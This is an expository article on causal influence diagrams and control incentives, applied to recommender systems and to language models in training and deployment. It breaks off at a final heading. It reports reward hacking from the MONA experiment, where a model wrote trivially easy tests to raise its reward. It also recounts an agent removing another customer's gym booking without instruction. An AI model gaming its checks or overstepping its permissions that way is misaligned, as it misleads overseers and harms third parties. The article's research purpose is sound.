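# Causal diagrams of language models in training and deployment, and what they say about incentives to influence the world

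## Causal influence diagrams and control incentives

A causal influence diagram is a graph of cause and effect in which one node is a decision and one or more others are utilities, the quantities that score the decision. Decision analysts such as Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed influence diagrams to help people make better choices, and the causal reading of the arrows comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal models. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies these diagrams to machine learning systems. The decision is the one the system makes, the utility is the objective its designers train it to optimise, and the graph shows which parts of the world an optimal system would have reason to respond to or influence. Safety theorists still use the diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses them to pose the problem of getting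 a model to report what it knows.

A system's outputs may change what people think and do, and those changes may or may not affect the system's score. The score gives the system a reason to steer those changes only if they affect it. Whether they do is a question for language models, which developers train on next-token prediction, the task of guessing the next piece of a text. The question is easier to understand first for a system that recommends posts.

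### Nodes, links and policies

In Everitt and colleagues' example, an algorithm chooses a series of posts to show a user. Its designers want it to get clicks by matching posts to the user's interests, not by showing polarising material that makes the user's clicks more predictable.

The posts are the decision, $D$, and the clicks are the utility, $U$. The remaining nodes are structure nodes (many authors call them chance nodes), which stand for facts about the environment: the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, and the user's opinions after seeing the posts, $O$. An arrow means that the first node directly affects the second. The original opinions affect both the system's model and the later opinions. The posts affect the later opinions, which in turn affect clicks. The posts also affect clicks directly, since some attract more clicks whatever the reader thinks.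 The arrows never form a loop, and in the 2021 definition no arrows leave a utility node.

The arrow from the system's model of the user to the posts is an information link, which shows what the system can observe when it decides. A policy is a rule that maps these observations, and possibly some random noise, to a decision. A policy is optimal if it gives the highest expected total utility, and there may be several optimal policies.

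The graph specifies only which variables can affect which others. To compute anything, one also needs a function for every node except the decision and a probability distribution over the background factors left out of the graph. Everitt and colleagues call this combination a structural causal influence model. Once someone supplies a policy, which serves as the decision's function, the result is an ordinary causal model, and one can ask what would have happened had some variable been different.

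### Value of control and response incentives

A variable has positive value of control if the decision-maker would gain by setting it, whether or not its decision can affect it. An older gloss, which Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, repeat, is the price one would pay a wizard to control the variable in the best possible way. Formally, let $g^X$ be a new rule for how the variable $X$ depends on its causes, and let $U_{g^X}$ be the utility once that rule is in force. Then $X$ has positive value of control if

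$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;<\; \max_{\pi,\,g^X}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g^X}].$$

The left side is the best score attainable as things stand, and the right side is the best score attainable when the decision-maker can also choose the rule for $X$. Controlling the user's later opinions would raise clicks directly, while making the model of the user more accurate would raise them indirectly, by allowing a better choice of posts. In the recommender's graph, every node except the decision can have positive value of control. This includes the user's original opinions, even though no choice of posts can change them.

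This concept is too broad to predict behaviour well. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) observe in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no means of bringing one about. They wanted a concept limited to what a decision can affect.

A response incentive concerns the opposite direction of influence, from the world into the decision. A variable $X$ has one if every optimal policy changes its decision when something changes $X$. In symbols, for every optimal policy there is some value $x$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the background factors such that

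$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon),$$

where $D_x$ is the decision that the policy would produce if an outside intervention set $X$ to $x$. The policy itself stays fixed during the intervention. The recommender may have a response incentive on the user's original opinions, because different opinions produce a different model of the user, and that calls for different posts.

The graphical test for a response incentive on $X$ first removes every information link that an optimal policy can ignore. A link can be ignored if its source adds no information about the achievable utility once the decision and the other observations are known. The test is then whether a directed path runs from $X$ to the decision. The test for value of control uses the same trimmed graph but requires a directed path from $X$ to a utility. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the response incentive test with a university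 that predicts applicants' grades. In their hypothetical cohort, race affects which school a student attended, and the school affects the grade. A predictor that sees the school can therefore have an incentive to respond to race, even though race is not an input. Gender affects neither schooling nor grades, so an accurate predictor can ignore it. Whether a response incentive is desirable depends on the variable. For example, designers would want a system to have an incentive to respond to its own shutdown button.

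### Influence through one variable

An agent has an instrumental control incentive, or control incentive for short, over a variable when controlling that variable is both useful to the agent and possible for it. This is difficult to define because a decision usually acts through several channels at once. For example, posts affect clicks both directly and through opinion, and the definition has to isolate the effect through opinion.

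To illustrate the construction with invented numbers, suppose the algorithm can show apolitical or political posts. Apolitical posts leave the user calm and get 5 clicks. Political posts agitate the user and get 6 clicks, but would get only 4 if the user stayed calm. The optimal policy is to show political posts.

If the algorithm had made the alternative decision $d$ and shown apolitical posts, the user's opinion would have been $O_d$, which is "calm" in this example. The nested counterfactual $U_{O_d}$ is the utility if $d$ had affected only the user's opinion and everything else had followed from the actual decision. Here, it is the number of clicks from a calm user who is shown political posts, which is 4. The actual utility, with an agitated user, is 6, so the decision's effect on opinion makes a difference of 2 clicks.

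For a general variable $X$, Carey and colleagues spell out the conditions in full. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there exists a set of observations $\mathbf{pa}$ with positive probability and an alternative decision $d$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}].$$

The condition must hold for every optimal policy, so there is no control incentive if even one optimal policy has no effect on expected utility through $X$. In mediation analysis, this effect is called a natural indirect effect of the decision on the utility. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the idea without symbols in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group. They imagine that the system has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it in every other way. There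 is a control incentive on $X$ if the first copy affects the utility.

The definition uses "not equal" rather than "less than", so a system can have a control incentive even when its influence on the variable lowers its utility. If the example is changed so that political posts would bring 8 clicks from a calm user and still bring 6 from an agitated one, showing them remains optimal, since 6 exceeds 5. The nested counterfactual is now 8, which differs from 6, so the control incentive is present, although the agitation now reduces the system's clicks. Intention is a stricter notion. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), it concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, whereas a control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would benefit or suffer from control over the variable.

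The definition also leaves out side effects. Suppose the posts change how the user votes, but votes don't affect clicks. Every optimal policy might then shift the vote in the same direction, even though there is no control incentive on it. A policy can therefore have a large and entirely predictable effect on a variable without a control incentive on that variable.

### The graphical criterion

The definition requires the functions and probabilities, which are seldom available. The graph gives a test that does without them. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with one decision admits a control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility that passes through $X$:

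$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U.$$

To admit an incentive means that at least one model compatible with the graph has it.

Soundness means that there is no control incentive on $X$ if no directed path runs from $D$ through $X$ to a utility. Without such a path, either no directed path leads from $D$ to $X$, or none leads from $X$ to a utility. In the first case, the decision cannot change $X$, so $X_d$ equals $X$ for every alternative $d$. In the second case, $X_d$ may differ from $X$, but no utility depends on $X$. In both cases, $U_{X_d}$ equals $U$ for every setting of the background factors, so the two expectations in the definition are equal. The argument holds for any policy and any choice of functions.

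Conversely, any graph that contains the path allows a model with a control incentive on $X$. In this model, the decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1, with utility 1. If the alternative decision 0 acts through $X$ alone, the copied value downstream is 0 and the utility falls to 0, so the model has a control incentive on $X$. So no test based only on the graph could correctly rule out more cases than this one.

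In the recommender's graph, only the clicks and the user's later opinions lie on a path from posts to clicks. The graph has no arrow from posts to the user's original opinions, so they are not on such a path. Everitt and colleagues suggest that if an emotional user is easier to predict, the incentive to influence later opinions might lead the algorithm to show posts that stir strong emotion, which may raise its click rate.

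Removing the incentive requires breaking the path from the posts, through the user's later opinions, to the reward. The designers can do little about the first half, since posts will affect opinions as long as people read them, but they can change the second half by changing the objective. Everitt and colleagues propose using a separately trained model of the user's preferences to predict how many clicks each post would receive, and rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. This reward depends on the posts and on the model of the user's original opinions. No arrow leads to it from the later opinions, so the graph admits no control incentive on them. A path from posts to predicted clicks remains, so the system still has an incentive to choose posts that the user would like.

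With the first set of invented numbers, the predictor would estimate 5 clicks for apolitical posts and 4 for political posts, because it estimates how a calm user would respond to each. The optimal choice switches to apolitical posts. But if political posts would get 5.5 clicks from a calm user, the redesigned system would still show them, and the user would still become agitated. The redesign removes the reward for changing the user's opinions, but the posts still have the same effect.

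It also depends on what the predictor has learned. If its training data come from users whose opinions earlier posts had already shifted, its predictions may incorporate that shift. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if offered individually, and Carey and colleagues mention showing only one post to each user. Carey and colleagues also note more generally that when one variable can stand in for another, an incentive on the first can produce the same decisions as an incentive on the second. In that case, the diagram is correct to omit a path, but the omission is of little practical use.

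### From the graph to a trained system

People often switch, without saying so, between three claims of different strength: that the graph admits a control incentive, that a particular model of the environment has one, and that a trained system acts on it.

A diagram that admits an incentive shows only that the incentive is possible. Suppose political posts bring 6 clicks whether the user is calm or agitated. The diagram may still contain the arrow from opinion to clicks, and so admit the incentive, but in this model the nested counterfactual equals the actual utility and the incentive is absent. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the graph can overstate incentives in this way. They thought the overstatement was mild, because a theorem by Christopher Meek shows that nearly all probability distributions make variables dependent where a graph allows it, and they expected a similar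 result to hold for incentives. If the path is missing, however, no model compatible with the graph has the incentive, so the method is more useful for ruling incentives out than for establishing them.

The definition refers to optimal policies, but training may not find one, so whether the model describes a trained system is an empirical question. Everitt and colleagues note that computational limits, the choice of learning algorithm and the interface with the environment also shape behaviour.

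In an experiment reported in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a language model learned to act on a control incentive. The model was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. It first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which those tests helped to score. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the first step a control incentive on later states and rewards, because that step is trained on the sum of all the rewards. The model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers then trained models so that each step counted only its own immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the step would be. According to their analysis, this removes that incentive. These models scored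 lower on the measured reward but better on the separate tests.

Behaviour matched the diagram in that case, but the researchers had designed the environment to make the trick available, and they do not claim that behaviour will always match. Their method removes the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning, but they warn that a model could still pursue such tricks if its developers had instilled a "character" in it by other means. So the third claim can fail because a system may not act on an incentive that the diagram shows, or may behave in a way for which the diagram shows no incentive.

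### Assumptions behind a verdict

Any conclusion about incentives drawn from a causal diagram depends on the diagram being correct. This requirement is easier to meet for an artificial system, because its designers choose the objective and the inputs, and many of the arrows follow from those choices. The remaining arrows cannot be determined from data alone. Everitt and colleagues give two diagrams that yield the same joint probabilities under every policy, though only one has an arrow from $X$ to the utility. If $X$ does affect the utility, using the other diagram leads to the wrong conclusion about control, and no amount of observed behaviour would reveal the mistake.

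A graph may also omit a channel that nobody had thought of. The 2019 paper cites a demonstration that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code, which in principle would let a player rewrite the score. Value of control is useful here, even though it flags too many variables to be a good predictor, because it identifies the variables that a system would gain from influencing if the graph were missing an arrow.

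The analysis assumes an optimal agent, an idealisation that Everitt and colleagues call almost always unrealistic. They defend it on the grounds that systems tend towards optimality as they become more capable, so the analysis should become more informative. The analysis also ignores the system's beliefs, though a system that is wrong about its environment may act on incentives that are absent from the true diagram. Finally, it assumes that the agent reasons about the effects its decision will cause, which some theories of rational choice do not require.

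The graph shows whether a variable has a control incentive, but not how strong that incentive is. A path through opinion that adds one click in a million counts the same as one that doubles the click rate. Comparing strengths requires the functions and probabilities as well. Diagrams with fixed arrows are also poorly suited to situations where the outcome at one node determines which variables affect each other later.

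The restriction to one decision is perhaps the easiest to overlook. An analyst with several decisions to model can treat the whole policy as a single choice made in advance, but this works only when there is a single agent, and it does not show which decision an incentive belongs to. The analyst can instead hold all but one decision fixed, but this can mislead when the other parts of the system adapt. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an actor-critic system, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's only objective is a good score from the critic, so under the single-decision criterion it has no control incentive on the state of the environment. But the critic learns to predict the real reward, which depends on that state, so the actor chooses actions as if it were trying to control the state. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the criterion can be used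 when no other mechanism adapts to the change being considered.

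## The training diagram of next-token prediction

Developers first train a language model on a large body of existing text. A program divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives the model a stretch of them, called the context. The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program compares this prediction with the label, which is the token that comes next in the text. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to give the label a higher probability. In offline training, the text exists before the model makes any prediction about it.

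### Context, prediction, label and score

In the causal influence diagram of a single prediction, the decision is the predicted distribution, $Q$. The context, $C$, and the label, $Y$, are structure nodes. The utility is the log score,

$$U = \log Q(Y),$$

which is the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the label. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the same quantity with the sign reversed. Another structure node, $S$, stands for the source of the text: the writer, what the writer knew and wanted, and the events that the text describes. The arrows are

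$$S \to C,\quad S \to Y,\quad C \to Y,\quad C \to Q,\quad Q \to U,\quad Y \to U.$$

The source affects both the context and the label. The context also affects the label, because writers continue from what they have already written. The arrow from $C$ to $Q$ is an information link, and the last two arrows show that the score depends on the prediction and the label. The grade predictor of Everitt and colleagues has much the same structure, with the applicant's school in place of the context and the grade in place of the label. They note that a diagram with one decision is adequate for supervised learning, in which a system learns to match given answers.

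The diagram has no arrow from $Q$ to $Y$ because the model's prediction does not affect the next token. If the corpus contains a news article from 2015, the article's next word is the same whether the model gives it a probability of 0.7 or 0.02. The training program uses the prediction to compute the loss and adjust the weights, and neither step changes the corpus. Earlier models may have written part of the corpus, but that text also exists before the current model makes predictions about it.

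A good model's predictions still correlate strongly with the labels, because both depend on the context. We leave out the arrow between them because we know how the training program works.

### Teacher forcing

In training, a model makes a prediction at every position in a text. With teacher forcing, the context at each position consists of the true earlier tokens, whatever the model predicted for them, so an early prediction cannot influence later ones in that text.

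*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, splits the sentence "The answer is a question" into four pairs of context and label. The first pair is "The" and "answer", and the last is "The answer is a" and "question". Suppose that after "The answer is" the model gives a probability of 0.8 to "simple" and only 0.05 to "a". Its loss at that position is about 3, but its prediction doesn't add "simple" to the text, so the next context is still "The answer is a".

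For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the total score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \log Q_i(x_{i+1}),$$

where $Q_i$ is the prediction made from the true tokens $x_1, \dots, x_i$. The diagram of the whole sequence therefore has one decision and one utility for each position. The only arrow out of $Q_i$ leads to its own score, $U_i$. No path leads from it to a later context, label or score.

A comment on the post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes a case in which a model would not gain by steering towards text that is easy to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first token of a text is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 0, the second token is always 0. After a 1, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so texts that start with 0 are easier to predict. An accurate first prediction has an expected loss of 0.693, and the second position adds 0.347 on average, for a total of 1.040. If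 the model instead gives 0 a probability of 0.9 at the first position, the expected loss there rises to 1.204. The second position still adds 0.347, because half the texts still start with 1, and the total rises to 1.551.

### The verdict for each node

The table shows what the diagram of a single prediction admits for each variable.

| Variable | Response incentive | Value of control | Control incentive |
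|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | Possible | Possible | No |
| Context | Possible | Possible | No |
| Label | No | Possible | No |
| Score | No | Possible | Possible |

The control incentive on the score is just the incentive to predict well. The label is the important case. It can have value of control without a control incentive, as a small example shows.

Suppose that after a certain context the next token is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. If the model gives A a probability of $q$ and B the rest, its expected loss is

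$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q).$$

This is smallest at $q = 0.7$, where it equals 0.611 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It is 0.693 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.765 at $q = 0.9$. The log score is a proper scoring rule, so predicting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. The remaining 0.611 comes from uncertainty that the context does not resolve, so no prediction can remove it.

If the predictor could set the label, it could make the next token A every time, predict A with certainty and reduce the loss to zero. The value of control is therefore the full 0.611 nats. Seeing the label before predicting would reduce the loss by the same amount, but the model's design blocks each position from reading later tokens.

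The test for a control incentive asks what would happen if an alternative prediction $q'$ affected the score only through the label. Since the prediction does not affect the label, $Y_{q'} = Y$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{Y_{q'}} \mid C] = \mathbb{E}[U \mid C] = -0.611.$$

The difference is zero for every $q'$, so there is no control incentive. If the model raises its probability for A to 0.99, A still comes next only 70% of the time, and the expected loss rises to 1.389. Because the path is missing, there is no control incentive for any corpus or any probabilities.

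The context can have a response incentive. Suppose the probability of A is 0.7 after one context and 0.2 after another. The log score has only one best prediction for each context, so every optimal policy must change its prediction when the context changes. If the probability were 0.7 after both contexts, the model could ignore the difference between them, and that difference would create no response incentive.

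The context can also have value of control. A predictor that could choose its own contexts could predict more accurately by choosing text with an obvious continuation, such as the alphabet. But no arrow leads from the prediction to the context, so there is no control incentive.

The source can have a response incentive because it affects the context. For example, a writer's plan shapes the words so far, and an accurate predictor uses those words to infer what the plan will lead the writer to say next. The predictor can be very sensitive to people's intentions without any training incentive to change them.

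### janus's statement of the argument

In *Simulators*, janus made this argument informally. Training a transformer on next-token prediction gives it no direct incentive to control its prompt (the context), janus wrote, because "it never generates text or otherwise influences its prompts during training".

Next-token training never samples the model's output and evaluates the consequences, so it does not reward the model for making text easier to predict, improving itself or resisting shutdown. Picturing the model as an agent that values accurate prediction would lead one to expect these behaviors, since all of them could help it score well. In the terms of the diagram, this expectation concerns value of control.

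For contrast, janus described a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. One such network that drew anime characters always gave them poses that hid their hands, which are hard to draw. The first network could avoid hands because the second judged whatever images it produced. A language model in offline training cannot avoid difficult passages this way, because the corpus determines what it has to predict.

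Commenters have disputed the essay's larger claim that "simulator" describes these models well. The argument about incentives does not depend on that claim, because it relies only on how training computes the score.

The diagram describes what training rewards, which is distinct from what the trained model computes, so it cannot show that a trained model has no goals. In footnotes, janus allowed that a model might come to have preferences about the consequences of its outputs, and added that it was unclear whether those preferences would concern text prediction or something else. Rewarding accuracy may also favour internal computation that pursues goals as a means to a better prediction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) lists several possibilities for what a trained language model is internally, including a loose collection of heuristics, an agent that minimises its loss, and an agent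 that maximises its predictive accuracy over the long run. An agent of the last kind could have reason to make the world more predictable if it got the chance. On a fixed corpus, however, it might make exactly the same predictions as a model with no such aim, and so get the same training score.

### Activations as the decision

So far, the decision has been the model's output. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, computes this output through a series of layers, whose intermediate results are called activations. Attention lets the computation at each position use activations from earlier positions. In training, the model's activations at one position can therefore affect its computation at later positions, even though its predicted tokens do not carry over.

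Let $H_i$ stand for the activations at position $i$. For any later position $j$, the diagram now contains the paths

$$H_i \to Q_i \to U_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_i \to H_j \to Q_j \to U_j.$$

If $H_i$ is the decision and the total score is the utility, the second path admits a control incentive on the later activations and predictions. The labels are still not on any path from the decision, because neither activations nor outputs change the corpus. So training gives the model an incentive to prepare for later tokens, but not to change them.

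*How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of a text that mentions the Eiffel Tower. The next word is very likely to be "is", and predicting it does not require knowing where the tower stands. Yet research on the computations inside language models has found that the models retrieve facts about a noun when it first appears. The model can then use those facts at a later position to answer a question about the tower's location.

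The comment that described the easy and hard texts also gives an example of how preparation differs from steering. A model has to predict two consecutive Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it. A shared component, $f$, processes the input, then $g_1$ predicts the first number and $g_2$ predicts the second. Suppose that $g_2$ is too small to compute its answer unaided. When the first answer is 55, $g_1$ could output 55.0000000000034, which hides the preceding number, 34, in the decimals. Adding 55 and 34 would give $g_2$ the right answer, 89. In training, however, $g_2$ receives the true first number instead of $g_1$'s output, so the hidden number never reaches it and only makes $g_1$ less accurate. The shared component is trained on both losses, so if its capacity is limited, it may sacrifice some accuracy on the first number to improve the second.

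Researchers have disagreed about whether to call this kind of training "myopic", or short-sighted. In a footnote to *Simulators*, janus qualified the claim that it is myopic, because attention rewards computation that helps with later tokens. Alex Turner objected in the comments that the pretraining objective isn't myopic, since updates flow back from later positions to the computation at the first one. Oliver Habryka replied that it still made sense to call it myopic "in the relevant way", though he was not confident.

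The disagreement largely disappears once one specifies the decision and the variable. If the decision is the activations, training rewards effects on later predictions, as Turner said. Whether the decision is the activations or the outputs, training does not reward effects on the text. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls training with this second property "consequence-blind". The post also points out that a consequence-blind objective can reward thinking about the future. For example, working out how the opponent would reply helps to predict the next move in the record of a chess game.

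### How much models prepare for later tokens

The activation diagram is compatible with an incentive to prepare for later tokens, but it cannot show the incentive's strength. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tried to measure it. They distinguished two explanations of why a model's activations contain information that helps with later tokens. Under "pre-caching", the model computes features for later use even if they are irrelevant to the current token. Under "breadcrumbs", the features that help with the current token happen to help with later ones too.

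To separate the two, they split up the gradient, the signal that tells the training program how to adjust each weight. Let $\theta_i$ be the copy of the weights in use at position $i$, and let $\ell_j$ be the expected loss at position $j$. The gradient of the total loss is then

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \Big( \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i + \sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j \Big).$$

The first term trains the model to improve the current prediction, and the inner sum trains it to prepare for later ones. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the inner sum. Later positions in these models can still read earlier activations, but training no longer shapes those activations to help later predictions. Wu and colleagues call the extra loss of the best myopic model the myopia gap, and use it to measure how much pre-caching matters.

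They first built a task on which pre-caching should help. At each step, a small transformer received a random number $x_n$. Usually it only had to repeat that number, but with probability $p$ it had to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. Computing each sine when its number arrives makes the sum easy, although the sine isn't useful at that step. With $p = 0.3$, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.003, while myopic training reached only 1.03. A model that always outputs zero would get 1.26. Ordinary models learned to pre-cache even at $p = 0.01$, when there is a 90% chance that no later step will need a given sine.

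The effect was much smaller in ordinary language. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, a gap of 0.12. A model that could not use activations from earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model still benefited greatly from breadcrumbs. Wu and colleagues also trained a model that took its past activations from the finished ordinary model, which left all of its own computation free for predicting the current token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, which suggests that preparing for later tokens only slightly reduced the ordinary model's accuracy on the current one.

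They found that pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. Those runs started from models that had already been trained normally, so they test this less directly than training from scratch would. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* mentions informal experiments that showed the same tendency in models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but gives no figures.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, later found a larger gap between myopic and ordinary training than Wu and colleagues had. They trained very small models on simple children's stories, and the loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. The two studies used different models and texts, and they also blocked the gradient differently. Wu and colleagues let later losses train the weights that convert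 past activations into a form that attention can read. Rofin and colleagues blocked that signal too, which may explain part of the larger gap. Their myopic models represented simple grammatical features about as well as ordinary ones, so the disadvantage of myopic training seems to involve more complex properties of the text.

Rofin and colleagues also examined Gemma 2, a much larger pretrained model. One can often decode upcoming tokens from a language model's current activations. In Gemma 2, the features that mattered most for later predictions, relative to the immediate one, contributed less to this decoding than other features did. They took this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs rather than pre-caching. A model can therefore carry information about upcoming tokens without having computed it for later use.

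*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether predicting the next token competes with storing information for later positions. The researchers inserted an extra step after every token to make the prediction, which left the original step free to store information. This lowered the loss by between 0.042 and 0.068 at all five sizes they tried, from 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters. Part of the gain came from the extra computation, since the improvement was about 0.02 over a model that used the same extra step for both jobs. That is close to the difference in loss that Wu and colleagues measured in GPT-2, although the two comparisons are not equivalent. Both results suggest that current and later predictions do compete in models of this size, but only modestly.

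How far ahead a model represents upcoming text also depends on the task. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on next-token prediction carried a lot of information about distant tokens when the task was to find a path, but mainly about the next few tokens when the text followed a formal grammar. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter test than decoding. Under this test, a model plans for a later token only if an internal feature both represents that token and influences whether the model produces it.

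A model could pass this test without contradicting the diagram. Human writers often choose a word with a later one in mind, as when a poet sets up a rhyme. Predicting such text accurately may require the model to represent the later word before it appears. Offline training rewards the model for working out what the writer was leading up to, but it cannot reward the model for changing the text, which is already written.

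### The weights as the decision

Training does not choose outputs or activations one at a time. It adjusts a single set of weights, $\theta$, which the model uses at every position in every text. The training diagram proper therefore has the weights as its decision and the total training score as its utility. For every position $i$ it contains the path

$$\theta \to H_i \to Q_i \to U_i.$$

The diagram now admits a control incentive on every activation and every prediction, because choosing good weights means choosing what the model computes. It still admits no control incentive on any context or label, because no arrow leads from the weights to the corpus. In the earlier example, A follows the context 70% of the time whatever the weights are, and the best weights give an expected loss of 0.611 nats. A corpus in which A always came next would allow a loss of zero, so the labels still have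 value of control.

The response incentives do change. The training program chooses the weights using the whole corpus, so the arrow into the decision now comes from the corpus instead of from a single context. The corpus can have a response incentive because the best weights depend on it. A large model might even memorise a small corpus and predict nearly every label with certainty. This would be an extreme response to the text and would remove almost all of the loss, but it would not change the text.

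When the weights are the decision, the diagram also includes a route that the activation diagram omits. Because every position uses the same weights, a feature that training develops for one position can appear at others where it is not needed. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing and found it in a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model represented squares that made no difference to the next legal move, though less reliably than squares that did. The training signal for these squares came from later predictions and from the shared weights, with none detectable from the immediate prediction. An unneeded feature is therefore weak evidence that a model is preparing for the future, and even weaker evidence that it is trying to influence the future.

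Myopic training does not change the verdict on labels. Ordinary training looks for weights that minimise $\sum_i \ell_i(\theta, \dots, \theta)$, where the arguments are the copies of the weights in use at positions 1 to $i$. The myopic condition of Wu and colleagues is that the weights $\tilde\theta$ satisfy

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta),$$

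so that each position does as well as it can while the computation at earlier positions stays fixed. The two kinds of training differ in whether they reward preparation for later positions, but both compute the loss on text that the weights cannot affect. Making a model myopic in this sense would therefore remove no incentive to influence the text, because offline training provides none in the first place.

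The diagram also has to cover the whole course of training, since each update affects the weights that the next update starts from. This dependence between updates creates no path from the weights to the labels as long as the choice of text does not depend on the model. Monea and colleagues, for example, gave all their models the same data in the same order. If developers instead used a model's errors to choose its next passages, the weights at one step would affect which labels came later. The words in each passage would still be the same, but the diagram would need an arrow from the weights to the selection of passages and could then admit a control incentive on that selection.

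## The deployment diagram of a model with fixed weights

When training ends, developers stop adjusting the weights and put the model to use. The model still computes a probability for every possible next token, but the rest of the text has not been written yet, so there is no label to score the prediction against. A program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, or picks the most likely one, and adds it to the output. This step, called sampling, turns predictions into text that people and machines can respond to.

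The deployment diagram therefore starts with

$$\theta \to Q, \qquad C \to Q \to A,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, now constant, $C$ for the context, $Q$ for the prediction and $A$ for the sampled output. What follows $A$ depends on how people use the model.

### Three paths from output to world

The simplest case is a person who reads the output and acts on it. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a model how many umbrellas will sell next month, reads "40" and orders 40. The new path is

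$$A \to \text{order} \to \text{stock}.$$

In training, a prediction about umbrella sales could affect only its own score, but in deployment it also affects how many umbrellas the shop stocks, depending on how much the shopkeeper trusts it. The prediction might also change the sales themselves, if the shop sells out at 40, but the causal path from prediction to stock exists either way.

In the second case, the sampled tokens return to the model's own context. This happens whenever a model writes more than one token:

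$$Q_t \to X_{t+1} \to C_{t+1} \to Q_{t+1}.$$

In deployment, $X_{t+1}$ is the token sampled from $Q_t$. Teacher forcing kept this path from $Q_t$ to $X_{t+1}$ out of training. A model that gives "simple" a probability of 0.8 after "The answer is" will write "simple" four times in five, and when it does, its next context will be "The answer is simple".

The two-token texts discussed earlier illustrate this path. Half of them were 0 followed by another 0, and half were 1 followed by either digit. In training, giving an opening 0 a probability of 0.9 only increased the model's loss. When the same model generates text, nine texts in ten begin with 0. The average uncertainty about the second token falls from 0.347 nats to 0.069, so the skewed prediction makes the text easier to predict. Many agents (programs that let a model take a series of actions) also save notes from finished tasks and read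 them later, which extends the path from one session to the next.

In the third case, the output is a tool call, a piece of text that a program executes as a command. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount an incident that ABC News reported in Australia. A man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his agent, which ran on the model Claude, whether it could move him up. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It removed the person at the front of the queue, and the man moved up to third. He had not told it to remove anyone and asked it to reverse the change, but it could not restore the reservation. The new path is

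$$A \to \text{booking system} \to \text{another customer's place} \to \text{the user's place}.$$

No person stood between the output and its effect. The booking system's reply went back into the context, so tool use usually includes the second path as well.

### Why a new path gives no verdict

All three new paths lead from an output into the world. A control incentive requires a path that continues to a utility, but none of these paths does, because nothing in the deployment diagram scores the result.

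The diagram has no decision either. In the training diagram, the prediction or the weights counted as the decision because the training program searched for values that would improve the score. Once the weights are fixed, the prediction follows from the context by an unchanging rule, so it is a structure node, like the stock that follows from the shopkeeper's order. Without decisions and utilities, an influence diagram is an ordinary causal graph. It can show that outputs affect the world, but control incentives are undefined in it. This result is weaker than the one for training, where the diagram had a decision and a utility, and the missing path ruled out an incentive.

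Joining the two diagrams gives a definite verdict. Let the weights be the decision and the training score the utility, and add the deployed model's outputs and their effects on the world, $W$:

$$\theta \to Q^{\text{train}} \to U^{\text{train}}, \qquad \theta \to Q^{\text{dep}} \to A \to W.$$

The weights may affect $W$ strongly, but training finished before deployment, so no arrow leads from $W$ back to the training score and there is no control incentive on $W$. The effects of deployment are side effects, like a recommender's influence on how users vote when their votes do not affect its clicks. This conclusion no longer holds if developers retrain the model on text or feedback that its outputs have affected.

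Two sets of weights can earn the same training score and still behave differently in contexts absent from the corpus. The score gives no reason to expect that training will produce the more harmful set, but it does not prevent that outcome. The joined diagram also cannot rule out that a model carries goals over from training.

### Ways to supply a utility

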